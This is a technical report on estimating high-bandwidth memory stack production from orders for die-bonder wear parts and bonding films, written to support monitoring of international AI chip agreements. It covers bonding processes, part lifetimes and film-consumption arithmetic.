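# Estimating high-bandwidth memory output from the wear parts and consumables of die bonders

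## How memory stacks are bonded and why a monitor would count them

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of thin chips stacked on top of one another, which exchange data through vertical wires in the silicon. Each stack has a base chip with usually 8, 12 or 16 memory chips above it. Memory makers assemble the stacks with die bonders, machines that pick up one chip at a time and join it to the chip below. The processors that train and run advanced AI systems depend on HBM, and only a few firms make it, so several proposals for international AI agreements include monitoring its production.

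Such an agreement might cap the number of AI chips a state makes, or require the state to declare them. A monitor, the state or international body that checks these declarations, would want to know how many HBM stacks the state actually produced. The trade in bonder parts is one possible source of evidence. A bonder's nozzles, heaters and pick-up tips wear out with use, and films or other materials go into every stack, so orders for these items should rise and fall with output. How closely they do so depends first on how makers build a stack.

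AI chips need HBM because processors now calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. According to An and Zhao's *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (2026), the industry solves this by placing the memory beside the processor on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects the two. The short distance allows a very wide connection. A stack of the HBM3E generation moves 1,024 gigabytes per second and an HBM4 stack moves 2,048, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by the Korean memory maker SK hynix. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip.

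A monitor can use a count of memory stacks to set an upper limit on the number of chips a state could make with them. If a chip design carries eight stacks (a number picked for illustration), a million stacks are enough for at most 125,000 chips, whatever the state declares about its processor plants.

### From wafer to finished stack

Work begins on the wafer, a round slice of silicon that holds several hundred memory chips. ServeTheHome reports that SK hynix etches vertical holes into the wafer, fills them with copper, adds the metal wiring, thins the wafer, processes its back side and then cuts it into chips. *Advanced Packaging Part 3* (Patel, 2022) gave a thickness of 30 micrometres for the chips in SK hynix's then-upcoming 12-high stack, roughly half the width of a human hair.

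The bonder then lifts one chip off the cut wafer with a collet, a small replaceable tip. The chip passes to the bond head, the moving assembly that holds, aligns, heats and presses it. The nozzle, a replaceable plate at the end of the bond head, touches the chip and grips it by vacuum. The machine lines up the solder bumps on the chip with the pads below, lowers the chip and releases it, then goes back for the next one. The base chips stay together on their own wafer throughout, so the machine builds the stacks side by side across it. At the end, the maker encloses the stacks in moulding compound, tests them and separates them.

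A 12-high stack takes 12 picks and 12 placements, so a million working stacks take at least 12 million of each. The true figure is higher because a stack that fails testing uses as many bonds as one that passes.

Failures are a concern because stacks with more chips have to fit into almost the same height. *A Study on the Advanced Chip to Wafer Stack*, by Lee, Park and colleagues, describes an 8-high stack built at SK hynix that was 720 micrometres tall, with 15-micrometre gaps between chips. ServeTheHome gives 775 micrometres for HBM4, which goes up to 16 chips. Fitting more chips into the same space means making them thinner, and thin chips warp. Lee and colleagues found that all the joints formed reliably only while the memory chips' warpage stayed within ±20 micrometres. They widened this to ±30 micrometres by changing the order in which they placed the chips, so that chips from the same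 part of the wafer, which tend to bend alike, were no longer stacked on top of each other.

### Two production routes

Samsung uses thermocompression with non-conductive film (NCF), an adhesive that lies between each chip and the one below. A thermocompression (TC) bonder, a die bonder that joins chips with heat and pressure, presses the chip down while the nozzle heats it. The solder melts, and the film flows into the gap around the bumps and hardens, so the chip is connected and glued before the next is placed. ZDNet Korea described this as Samsung's process in April 2026, and Samsung itself says it uses the method for its 12-high HBM3E. Micron, the third large maker, also uses film, according to the market-research firm TrendForce.

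In the film route, the bonder does nearly all of the joining, and each chip gets its own cycle of heat and force. Eitan, in *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, a white paper from the bonder maker ASMPT, lists temperatures of up to 400 °C and forces of up to 300 newtons (about the weight of 30 kilograms) for the company's TC bonder. These are the machine's limits, not the settings of any HBM line. Eitan counts tight control of the gap between chips among the film route's advantages, and lower throughput and higher cost among its drawbacks. ASMPT has a newer process of its own to promote, but the lower throughput follows from the method, because the machine has to finish bonding one chip before it starts the next.

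SK hynix uses the other method, mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF), which it introduced in 2019. In the process Lee and colleagues describe, the machine dips each chip in flux, a liquid that cleans the solder, and sets it on the stack without pressing. Once all the chips are in place, an oven melts every solder bump in every stack on the wafer at once. Moulding compound then fills the gaps and encloses the stacks in a single step. Because nothing presses on the chips during stacking, the designers could add more metal bumps, which carry heat away, and the memory chips ran 14 °C cooler than in a film-bonded stack doing the same work.

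In this original form the bonder does little more than place chips. The newer version adds a heating step. SK hynix says that for its 12-high HBM3 in 2023, with chips 40% thinner than before, it began applying a brief burst of high heat to each chip as it lands. This fuses the bumps to a thin pad below and keeps the chip flat until the oven stage. The company does not name the machine that applies the heat, but it is probably the bonder, because SK hynix buys TC bonders in quantity and TrendForce reports that those from the Korean firm Hanmi Semiconductor can serve either route. TrendForce (2026) expected SK hynix to keep this process for 16-high HBM4.

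Both routes need one pick and one placement per memory chip, so the number of bonder cycles in a stack is the same. The heat, force and materials differ, however, so a nozzle may last for a different number of chips on an SK hynix line than on a Samsung line. To estimate output from parts, a monitor would have to know which route a plant uses, and could not infer this from the sale of a bonder that can serve both.

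A third method, hybrid bonding, could invalidate the estimate. It joins copper and insulator surfaces directly, with no solder bumps or film. According to SK hynix, the machine places chips at room temperature and a later bake above 200 °C forms the bonds. A monitor would then have neither film nor heated bond heads to count. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that nobody had yet used hybrid bonding commercially for HBM. TrendForce (2026) reported the same month that the industry expected it to be introduced gradually from late 2026 or 2027, with 16-high products. One of ZDNet Korea's sources mentioned plans to use it for only some of the layers in a stack, in which case TC bonders would stay in the production line.

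### Machines, utilization and throughput

Few companies make these bonders. Besides Hanmi and ASMPT, TrendForce lists Samsung's subsidiary SEMES, Hanwha, Toray and Shinkawa as suppliers to the three memory firms. With so few sellers, delivery and order figures reach the press fairly often. TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix* (2024) cited a Korean newspaper's report that SEMES had delivered nearly 100 TC bonders over the previous year, and TrendForce (2025) reported that Micron had ordered around 50 from Hanmi. These figures count machines delivered or ordered, not HBM output.

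Three quantities need to be kept apart. The number of machines installed is a stock, built up over years. Throughput is the number of good HBM stacks completed per month or year, and it is the figure a monitor wants. Utilization connects the two: it is actual output as a share of what the installed machines could produce if they never stopped and every stack passed its test. In symbols,

throughput = M × (r × h ÷ n) × U

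where M is the number of machines, r the chips one machine can bond in an hour, h the hours in the month, n the memory chips in a stack and U the utilization.

Suppose a monitor knows that a state has exactly 100 bonders, all working on 12-high stacks. Patel gave a rate of 500 to 1,000 chips an hour for an advanced TC bonder, so 100 machines running nonstop could make 3 to 6 million stacks in a 720-hour month. If utilization is between 40% and 90%, a range assumed for this example, output is between 1.2 and 5.4 million stacks. The high estimate is 4.5 times the low one, even though the machine count is exact. If the monitor does not know whether the stacks are 8 or 16 chips high, the range widens to between 0.9 and 8.1 million, and that ratio doubles to nine.

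The real uncertainty may be larger still, because Patel's rates date from January 2022 and describe TC bonders in general. A given HBM line could run at a speed outside that range. Speed also depends on the bonding route. SK hynix has claimed, in a statement carried by TechPowerUp, that MR-MUF made its process four times as productive by shortening it. The company is describing its own technology, but even half the claimed gain would change the estimate as much as the whole range of Patel's rates does.

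Some bonders make no HBM. By Patel's count, Intel owned nearly 300 in early 2022, far more than its advanced packaging needed, and used many of them on ordinary processor packages where a cheaper machine would have done. I-Connect007 reports that ASMPT has sold other machines for logic chips. Some bonders are on a production line only for testing, but an inspector walking through the plant would still count them. ZDNet Korea describes a joint evaluation planned by Samsung and ASMPT. In this kind of evaluation, the supplier installs a finished machine on the customer's line to test its performance and reliability.

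A machine count gives an upper limit on output, so a monitor can tell that a declaration is false if it exceeds what the state's bonders could make. But the monitor is worried about under-declaration, such as a state that makes 5 million stacks a month and declares 2 million. The 100 bonders in the example above are consistent with both figures, so counting them would not reveal the violation.

Nozzles and collets wear with each chip they handle, so purchases of them should reflect M and U together, without the monitor having to know either one. Similarly, knowing how many tyres a taxi firm bought last year allows a fair guess at how far its taxis drove, which the number of taxis alone does not.

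### What existing proposals cover

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) come closest to asking for such a method in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts work toward AI far beyond human ability. Article VI directs the coalition's technical body to coordinate the monitoring of chip production facilities and of "key inputs to chip production". The activities to monitor include HBM fabrication, along with logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not in place. The coalition's Executive Council may also limit how many AI chips members make in a year, which would require a measure of output as well as a list of machines.

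Article II of the draft counts "advanced-packaging equipment" as AI chip manufacturing equipment, which presumably includes bonders, and Article VI requires any transfer of such equipment to be authorized and tracked. The notes on that article give only one example of a key input, the lithography machine that prints the finest circuits. Neither article mentions nozzles, heaters, films or any other part or consumable, and the draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex. It is therefore unclear whether a spare nozzle would count as equipment. If it did, every order for one would pass through the coalition's approval system, and the monitor would already have the sales record.

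Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight proposals, including Scher and colleagues', by the problem each measure addresses. They found eleven kinds of measure for keeping new chips under control, none of which concerns parts or consumables. Six of the eight proposals would track chip production, and two would put export controls on chip plants' equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten think production monitoring is feasible because only SK hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM and there are only a handful of packaging sites. This reasoning holds less well for a state that builds its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues note China is doing. They also suggest tracking chip-making equipment as a further safeguard, which for bonders would give the monitor a reliable M but leave U unknown.

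*Verification for International AI Governance*, the 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is less relevant here. They focus on AI chips and the data centres that house them because they consider physical hardware easier to control than data or algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten say the report covers both plant inspections and production tracking, but no heading in its long table of contents mentions memory or packaging.

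Other proposals also work at the level of whole chips, plants or machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) would have states declare their AI chips and the machines that make them, which amounts to a machine count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onward to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. No published study appears to have estimated HBM output from orders for bonder parts. Such an estimate has to start with the parts and how many chips each one handles before a technician replaces it.

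## How the heated bond head and pick-up tools wear out

Wear parts are the parts of a bonder that technicians replace after a number of cycles. They help a monitor estimate output only if each one handles a fairly predictable number of chips, called its part life. Part life is measured in picks for parts that lift chips, such as collets, and in bonds for parts that join them. Suppose, for illustration, that a collet lasts 100,000 picks. A million 12-high stacks take at least 12 million picks, and so at least 120 collets. If a better collet lasts 200,000 picks, the minimum falls to 60, and a monitor who did not know about the change would conclude that output had halved.

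HBM makers do not appear to publish how long these parts last. But patents, data sheets and conference papers describe what damages each part and how a plant decides to replace it, and a few give figures from other kinds of bonding.

### Ejector pins and collets

After cutting, the chips sit on a sheet of adhesive tape. Ejector pins push each chip up from below while the collet grips it from above by vacuum and peels it off the tape. The pins are usually made of a hard material such as tungsten carbide, but their tips still wear with repeated contact. A worn or bent pin can crack a chip or leave it stuck to the tape, especially if the chip is only 30 micrometres thick. For very thin chips, some machines replace the pins with flat blocks that loosen the tape in stages. *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, a specification for a TC bonder made by the Dutch company Besi, lists ejector pin inspection as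 an option, so at least some plants probably replace pins when they look worn. No figure for how long the pins last seems to be public.

Collets can be soft or hard. Nuponcorp Phils' *Die Pick-Up Tools Philippines*, a supplier's catalogue page, recommends rubber tips for delicate chip surfaces and offers a heat-resistant rubber for temperatures up to 250 °C. It also lists carbide tips for a long life, but doesn't state how many picks either type lasts. *Bonding Apparatus, Determination Apparatus, and Method of Manufacturing Article*, a 2025 patent application, covers the collets of both the pick-up head and the bond head, and names fluoro rubber, a hard plastic called PEEK and stainless steel as materials. According to the application, a collet gets damaged or dirty after holding many chips. Its grip weakens, and it then fails to pick up a chip, drops it or lets it shift, so the chip lands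 out of line.

In one invention, the bonder's control computer works out when to change each collet. It keeps a running total for each one, which can include the number of picks or bonds, the current that drives each press, the air pressure that bends the chip during bonding, and the time the collet spends holding chips. Once the total passes a preset limit, a mechanical hand can discard the old collet and fit a new one. In another version, the plant changes the collet when inspection of the finished bonds shows misplaced chips or electrical faults typical of a damaged collet.

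A simple limit on the number of picks would suit a monitor best, because collet orders would then rise in step with the number of chips handled. *Wire bonding method and apparatus*, a patent for machines that connect chips with fine wires, already describes a counter that registers each contact of the tool and detects when the total reaches a preset number. Limits on force or holding time would tie collet orders less closely to chip numbers, since a plant that presses harder or holds each chip for longer changes its collets after fewer chips. The 2025 application also allows the computer to revise the limit using data from other bonders. A plant could therefore go from 100,000 to 130,000 picks per collet (again for illustration) without buying a different collet and without anyone outside the plant knowing.

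Plants also replace collets that still work. Takano and Okamoto (2016), inventors at the Japanese firm Fasford Technology, note in *Die bonder and bonding method* that a change of chip size requires a different collet, and that plants may change collets more often to keep the chip's surface clean and undamaged. The patent application *Collet Replacement Mechanism* (2024) describes magnetically mounted collets that the machine can swap by latching the old one into a storage unit. Faster swaps make early replacement cheaper because the bonder loses less working time.

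New HBM generations could cause a burst of orders for the same reason. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch Wide TC Bonder*, Hanmi plans to release a bonder by the end of 2026 for a type of HBM with larger memory chips. A plant switching to this type would presumably need a full set of new collets and nozzles before it made any stacks.

### The thermal cycle

The pick-up head passes the chip to the nozzle on the bond head, and from this point heat causes much of the wear. This also applies to HBM4, which TC bonders can still make because the standards body JEDEC relaxed the limit on stack height, according to Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025).

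The fullest public account of the cycle comes from engineers at the bonder maker Kulicke and Soffa. Colosimo, Clauberg and colleagues, in *High Productivity Thermo-Compression Flip Chip Bonding*, described it in 2014 for ordinary processor-type packages as well as small stacks. On the film route, it runs as follows:

1. The nozzle takes the chip at no more than about 80 °C. The film on the chip's underside is touching the collet at this moment, and a hotter nozzle would melt the film or glue it to the collet.
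2. Cameras align the chip with the pads below. The nozzle can warm up, but only to between 100 and 150 °C, depending on the film, which must not become too liquid.
3. The head lowers the chip slowly until it makes contact, then presses, and the film begins to flow.
4. The heater raises the temperature to around 280 °C. The solder melts and the film hardens.
5. The nozzle lets go, possibly while still near its peak temperature, because the hardened film holds the chip in place. It then cools to 80 °C on its way to the next chip.

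Bonding each chip therefore heats and cools the nozzle and heater by about 200 °C, and a 12-high stack requires 12 of these cycles. Colosimo and colleagues measured a slightly larger swing on their own machine, from 60 °C to 280 °C and back in about 4 seconds, including one second at the peak temperature. The nozzle surface heated at 200 °C per second, and in a companion test it cooled from 280 °C to 160 °C at an average of 135 °C per second. Other machines of the time took 7 to 15 seconds per cycle.

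These rates have probably not changed much since. Slides on TC bonding by the engineer Hugo Pristauz gave heating rates of 200 to 300 °C per second in 2016. Besi markets the Datacon machine for stacked memory and lists a heating rate of 200 °C per second, a cooling rate of 100 °C per second and a top temperature of 420 °C. The machine uses flux instead of film. The makers of the bonders used on HBM lines publish less about their heads, so the rates there could be higher.

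A plant could reduce wear on these parts by heating them more slowly, but bonding would take longer and solder lower in the stack could melt again. When Colosimo and colleagues stacked four thin chips without film, they needed a heating rate near 200 °C per second. At about 100 °C per second, some of the solder in the layers below remelted before the top layer had joined properly. Fast heating finishes the top joint before much heat has travelled down.

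Cooling also strains the parts. Lin modelled how long a heater takes to cool from 400 °C to 50 °C in *Advanced Ceramic Heaters*, an article from the heater maker Watlow. In the model, cooling takes more than 250 seconds in still air, about 55 seconds with air blown over the heater, and 8.7 seconds with water flowing through a steel block fixed to its underside. A bonder that places hundreds of chips an hour needs forced cooling, so very hot parts are fixed to fairly cold ones, and they expand by different amounts in every cycle.

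### The nozzle

Nozzles are typically made of a hard material that conducts heat well, often a ceramic, and they have to be extremely flat. Pristauz gave a figure of about 1 micrometre over a width of 10 millimetres, and Besi specifies ±1 micrometre for its tool. A nozzle worn by 3 micrometres presses some bumps harder than others, and in the 8-high stack that Lee and colleagues described, the gap between chips was only 15 micrometres. The same nozzle might still be good enough for a product with larger bumps, so a part life measured on another product may overstate the life for HBM, even if the machine, force and temperature are the same.

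Adhesive can also damage the nozzle. When the head presses a chip into paste or film, some of it can squeeze out at the edges, climb onto the top of the chip and stick to the nozzle. The residue makes the nozzle less flat and can block its vacuum holes. Colosimo and colleagues found this a substantial risk with paste on chips thinner than about 100 micrometres, and expected some trouble with film on very thin chips. HBM chips are about a third of that thickness or less. DKSH's *HANMI*, a distributor's page on the Korean firm's TC bonders, lists contamination inspection and a "film assist" mode among their features. This mode presumably puts a release film between nozzle and chip, which would keep the nozzle clean and make it last longer.

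Kim, Kang and Ha (2020), in *Chip Bonding Apparatus, a System for Replacing Bonding Tool Assembly*, a Samsung patent application, explain that a nozzle fixed directly to the heater may also bend, crack or fall off because of mechanical and thermal stress passed through the joint. A bent nozzle can break the chips it presses. Their design instead clamps the nozzle between two frames held together by electrostatic force or small grippers. The bonder can automatically replace the nozzle with a spare from a storage unit. On the Besi machine, a technician changes the pick and place tools by hand.

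A plant can replace nozzles after a set number of bonds, as in the 2025 patent application, or when an inspection finds dirt, damage or tilted chips. Because nozzles must stay within tight flatness limits, inspection probably prompts most replacements. Orders would then depend on how clean the process is as well as how many chips pass through it. A plant that fixed a film overflow problem would buy fewer nozzles while making just as many stacks. There seems to be no published figure for how many bonds a nozzle lasts, for HBM or any other product.

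### The ceramic heater

The heater sits behind the nozzle and is usually a plate of aluminium nitride, a ceramic, with a heating element inside. When it heats quickly, some regions get hotter and expand more than others, and over many cycles the stress can crack the plate. Lin chose aluminium nitride because it conducts heat well and expands little. In his model, the peak stress in alumina, a cheaper and more common ceramic, was about three times as high.

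Lin also gives the only published heater life that bears on die bonding. Watlow made a series of 55 by 10 by 1.5 millimetre heaters and cycled them between 100 °C and 700 °C. A Weibull analysis, a standard way to estimate lifetimes from when test pieces fail, gave an average life of about 460,000 cycles. Lin's article seems to date from around 2007, because Mobility Engineering's *Advanced Ceramic Heaters Improve IC Packaging and System Performance* (2007) covered the same subject under nearly the same title.

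Besi rates its machine at up to 1,000 chips an hour on two bond heads, or 500 cycles an hour per head. At that rate, a heater with this 460,000-cycle life would last 920 hours, or about 38 days of nonstop work. A plant would then order heaters often enough for a monitor to use the orders to track its output over a year.

But the figure does not apply directly to HBM. Watlow's heaters went through a swing of 600 °C, three times that of the film cycle, which should have shortened their lives. However, they heated at no more than about 150 °C per second, and faster heating creates larger temperature differences inside the plate. A bonder's heater also has to withstand the pressing force, up to 250 newtons on the Besi machine. The film cycle's smaller swing probably matters most, so a heater on an HBM line may well last for more than 460,000 bonds. This is a guess from the physics that no published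 test confirms. The average life is also a poor guide to when a single heater will fail, since some fail much earlier than others.

Newer data sheets do not show how many heating cycles a heater lasts. Watlow's *ULTRAMIC® Advanced Ceramic Heaters* (2023) gives limits of 600 °C and 150 °C per second, and Cerameric's *SEMIXICON Aluminum Nitride (AlN) Pulse Heater* claims high durability under repeated heating but gives no number of cycles. Heaters also vary in size. Besi's *9800 TC next*, the brochure for a newer bonder, lists a 35-millimetre heater and plans for a 70-millimetre one.

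A failing heater produces uneven or inaccurate temperatures. Besi offers a calibration station that checks the bond head's temperature between 20 and 240 °C to within 1 °C, and the machine stops with an alarm when a monitored value leaves its permitted range. Plants therefore probably replace heaters when they fail or drift, although a cautious plant might replace them earlier, after a set number of cycles. Heaters are also hard to count from tool orders, because an order for 100 bonding tools could include 100 heaters for one machine and none for another. Besi describes its bond tools as having the heater, cooler and temperature sensor built in, whereas in Samsung's patent application the nozzle comes off and the heater stays in place.

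### The tool holder

The tool holder fixes the nozzle and heater to the rest of the bond head. It sits between the hot heater and a cool mounting, so it expands and contracts with each bond, even though it does not touch the chip. In Pristauz's 2016 slides, a holder made of one material cracked after more than 30,000 cycles, while a holder made of another lasted for more than 2 million.

At 500 bonds an hour, the weaker holder would last about two and a half days and the stronger one about five and a half months. Making a million 12-high stacks takes at least 12 million bonds, which would use up about 400 of the weaker holders or 6 of the stronger ones. These figures are rough because Pristauz gave both lifetimes as minimums.

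Suppose a monitor studied a plant with the weaker holders and estimated that it used 400 holders per million stacks. The plant then switches to the stronger material and keeps making a million stacks a year. The monitor sees orders for 6 holders and, using the old ratio, estimates annual output at 15,000 stacks. The monitor can't tell from the number of holders ordered whether production has collapsed or the holder has improved.

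The error is also likely to help a cheating state. Machine makers compete to make parts last longer, because every replacement stops the line, and Besi now advertises a "new thermal stress resistant tool holder". Plants order longer-lasting parts less often, so an outdated ratio makes output look smaller than it is. To correct for this, the monitor would need to know which version of a part each plant buys and measure how long every new version lasts before using it in an estimate.

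### The bond-head actuators

Actuators are the motors that move the bond head and press the chip down. The head on the Besi machine has seven. Three set the chip's position and rotation, two control height and force during the bond, and two adjust the tilt of the tool. Their bearings and other moving parts wear, which a plant would notice as a loss of accuracy. Besi specifies placement to within 2 micrometres, and the machine calibrates itself.

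The makers give no service life for these motors. A plant probably replaces them when they fail or during a scheduled overhaul, and they should last much longer than the heated parts. If overhauls happen at fixed dates, a bonder that ran for half the year needs the same parts as one that ran all year. An analyst could then use motor orders to estimate how many bonders a plant has, but would learn little about how much the plant uses them.

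### Published part lives

Only the heater and the tool holder have published lifetimes, and neither figure comes from an HBM line. The rules in the last column are partly inferred from the inspection and replacement systems described above.

| Part | Published life | Machine and process | Year | Likely rule for replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejector pin | None | Besi TC bonder, needle inspection optional | Undated | On inspection or failure |
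| Collet | None; limit set separately for each collet | Die bonder in *Bonding Apparatus, Determination Apparatus, and Method of Manufacturing Article*, any bonding method | 2025 | By count, on inspection, or when the chip type changes |
| Nozzle | None | Heated bonder in Samsung's application, chips with adhesive | 2020 | On inspection, or by count |
| Ceramic heater | About 460,000 cycles on average | Watlow bench test, 100 to 700 °C | About 2007 | On failure or drift in temperature |
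| Tool holder, weaker material | Cracked after more than 30,000 cycles | TC bonding, Pristauz | 2016 | On failure |
| Tool holder, stronger material | More than 2 million cycles | TC bonding, Pristauz | 2016 | On failure or at overhaul |
| Actuators | None | Besi TC bonder, seven per head | Undated | On failure or by calendar |

The two lives for the tool holder differ by a factor of at least about 60, if the weaker one failed soon after 30,000 cycles. A monitor would use part orders to estimate utilization, which in the earlier example was between 40% and 90%, a factor of 2.25. Unless the monitor knows the part life to within a smaller factor than that, the orders would add nothing to what can be learned from counting machines.

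### Full soldering and tacking

Wear also depends on how much of the joining the bonder does. On the film route, the nozzle, heater and holder go through a full heat cycle for every chip, under high force and with adhesive close to the nozzle. The film route should therefore wear these parts out faster per chip than any other common method. Some later films can reduce the strain because they tolerate a nozzle at 150 °C when it picks up the chip, which would cut the temperature swing from 200 °C to about 130 °C.

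In the original form of MR-MUF, SK hynix's oven method, the bond head did not need to heat rapidly, so any heater and holder it had would have lasted for a very large number of chips. The nozzle still touched every chip, but there was no film to stick to it. Flux can cause downtime, though, and Besi lists preventing this among its machine's features.

SK hynix's newer version, which heats each chip in a short, hot burst, falls somewhere in between. Colosimo and colleagues put the nozzle's limit at about 100 °C when dipping a chip in flux, because a hotter nozzle would evaporate the flux or activate it too early. If the burst then reaches 280 °C, the swing is about 180 °C, nearly as large as on the film route. The time at high temperature can be shorter because there is no film to harden. Heaters and holders on such a line might wear out after almost as few bonds as on a film line, or last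 for many more if the burst stays cooler. SK hynix's description of a brief, high heat isn't enough to tell which.

The patent document *Mounting apparatus and mounting system* describes another arrangement, in which one head tacks the chips into a temporary stack and a second head then heats and presses the whole stack at once. The pressing head goes through one full heat cycle per stack instead of one per chip. At Lin's heater life of 460,000 cycles, a million 12-high stacks would use up about 26 heaters if the bonder soldered each chip separately, but only about 2 on the pressing head in this arrangement. The tacking head would add some wear at lower temperatures.

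Collet wear should vary least between these bonding methods, because a machine has to lift every chip off the tape whichever method is used. A monitor who did not know a plant's bonding method could still estimate how many chips it had stacked from the number of collets it used, if someone first measured how many picks a collet lasts on an HBM line.

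## Bonding films and other materials used up in each stack

Bonding materials are the films, liquids and compounds that stay in the stack, or that a plant uses once per bond or per wafer. For a given process, the amount used per bond or wafer is nearly fixed, so a plant can't cover two wafers with one wafer's worth of film, though it can make a nozzle or a collet last longer. A monitor could measure that amount during one visit to a plant, but would have to follow many collets from installation to replacement to learn how long they last.

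However, most of these materials are specific to a particular bonding process, so a plant that changes its process may stop buying a material altogether while making just as many stacks.

### Non-conductive film

NCF, the adhesive between the chips on the film route, is the material most closely tied to memory stacking. Plants apply it to whole wafers, so chips that fail their electrical tests get film too. 3D InCites describes an LG Chem process in which a machine peels off the film's cover sheet, presses the film onto the wafer in a vacuum so that no air stays trapped around the solder bumps, and then peels off the backing. After the wafer is cut, each chip goes to the bonder with its own piece of film.

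Film thickness varies more than film area. *3D packaging technologies benefit from proven underfill protection*, a white paper from the German chemicals firm Henkel, lists thicknesses of 12 to 52 micrometres, and MarketPublishers' *Global Non-Conductive Film for Semiconductor (HBM) Market 2024* (2024) sorts HBM film into classes of 10, 15 and 20 micrometres. *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, a set of TrendForce slides by Hsu (2025), gives the gap between chips in a 16-high HBM4 stack as only about 5 micrometres, so the film will probably get thinner. A monitor should count film by length or area, because orders measured in kilograms would fall as the film got thinner, even if the number of wafers stayed the same.

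The Japanese firm Resonac appears to dominate the supply of non-conductive film (NCF). A Resonac slide, based on the company's own 2024 data, claims 100% of the world market for a material "for HBM", which is probably NCF. But GII Research, a seller of market reports, also names Henkel, Namics and WaferChem as key makers, and LG Chem offers the film for HBM on its *Non-Conductive Film* page. Resonac's figure can only be right if these firms sold almost nothing to HBM lines that year.

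GII Research estimates world sales of HBM film at $6.5 million in 2023, with 88% going to Korea and the rest to Taiwan, and forecasts $34 million for 2030. Such estimates are rough, but a big new buyer should stand out even if the market were several times larger. Supply is growing quickly. According to Bailey's *Resonac to expand production capacity for semiconductor materials*, Resonac planned to spend 15 billion yen to raise its capacity for NCF and a heat-conducting sheet to between 3.5 and 5 times the earlier level, in stages from 2024.

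### How much film a million stacks need

Suppose a state makes a million 12-high stacks using the film route. Each memory chip has film beneath it, so the state needs 12 million usable chips. If a 300-millimetre wafer yields 500 usable chips and takes 0.3 metres of film, that means covering 24,000 wafers with 7.2 kilometres of film. Both per-wafer figures are optimistic assumptions.

A published chip size can replace part of the first one. Patsnap's *The HBM Wars*, a blog post from a patent-data company, gives 121 square millimetres for Samsung's HBM3 and HBM3E chips. A standard approximation for the number of whole chips on a round wafer is

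sites = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A the chip's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, which gives 584. The second subtracts about 61 for the incomplete chips around the edge. That leaves roughly 520 sites, so 500 usable chips would mean that 96% of them work.

Real yields can be far lower. TechPowerUp reported in 2025 that Samsung had reached 50% to 70% in tests of the memory process it planned to use for HBM4. An established process should do better than this new one, so the range serves here as a pessimistic case. The range also comes from a later generation than the chip size used here.

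Some finished stacks fail as well. If one bad joint between two chips ruins a 12-high stack, and 98% of the joints are good, only about 78% of stacks pass (0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times). The film in the failed stacks is lost. With both kinds of scrap,

film length = N × n × w ÷ (C × y × s)

where N is the number of good stacks, n the memory chips per stack, w the film length per wafer, C the chip sites per wafer, y the share of chips that work and s the share of stacks that pass. For a million good 12-high stacks and 0.3 metres of film per wafer, the results are:

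| Usable chips per wafer | Stacks that pass | Wafers | Film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 24,000 | 7.2 km |
| 364 (70% of 520) | 100% (assumed) | 33,000 | 9.9 km |
| 260 (50% of 520) | 100% (assumed) | 46,000 | 13.8 km |
| 260 (50% of 520) | 80% (assumed) | 58,000 | 17.3 km |

Larger chips would raise these figures. Hsu says HBM chips keep growing, by around 15%. If Samsung's chip grew by that much, about 450 would fit on a wafer, and the worst case in the table would rise to 20 kilometres.

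The film length per wafer is also a minimum, because 0.3 metres is the width of the wafer alone. If the laminating machine left 5 centimetres between wafers, the first case would need 8.4 kilometres of film. An inspector can easily correct this error by reading the spacing setting off the machine.

Yield is harder to estimate. The table's highest figure is 2.4 times its lowest, about the same spread as the utilization range of 40% to 90% assumed earlier. A monitor who knew nothing about yields would therefore learn little more from film than from counting bonders and guessing how busy they were. Yields also tend to improve as a process matures. A plant that went from 50% to 70% working chips would make 40% more stacks with no change in its film orders.

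Film sets a firmer upper limit on output than any wear part, because a plant can use a nozzle past its expected life but can't get more chips out of a wafer than fit on it. Even if every chip and every stack worked, 24,000 wafers with 520 chips each would make at most 1.04 million 12-high stacks.

The limit holds only if the monitor knows about every roll. The 24,000 wafers have a combined area of about 1,700 square metres, and covering that area with film 15 micrometres thick takes only about 25 litres of adhesive. A shipment that small would be hard to notice, so the monitor would depend on sales records. Some of the film may also go into other products. DKSH, the distributor of Hanmi's bonders, attributes demand for them to both HBM and DDR5, a more common type of memory.

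### Release film, flux and moulding compound

Some bonders also seem to use up release film, which lies between the nozzle and the chip and never becomes part of the stack. Two of the four Hanmi models that DKSH lists offer this "film assist" mode. It isn't in the feature lists for the other two, which have four bond heads and press with low force. DKSH doesn't name a film maker or give the amount of film used per bond.

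Such films can do more than protect the nozzle. *Gang-bonding CoC assembly by NCF-TCB using newly developed bonding force leveling film* (2018) describes a bonder that pressed three chips of different heights at once, with film between the chips and the head. With a film of PTFE, the non-stick plastic, some electrical connections failed. The paper also covers tests of a new film designed to even out the height differences. Yole Group's *Hitachi bond force leveling for Thermocompression Bonding (TCB)* covers a related material that Hitachi Chemical, now part of Resonac, promoted in 2016 as a way to speed up TC bonding.

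If a bonder used 15 millimetres of fresh release film for each chip (an assumption based on a chip about 11 millimetres wide), a million 12-high stacks would use at least 180 kilometres of it. Film use would then reflect nearly every bond, including those in stacks that later failed. But a plant that pressed several chips through one piece of film would use much less, and it isn't clear that any HBM line uses release film.

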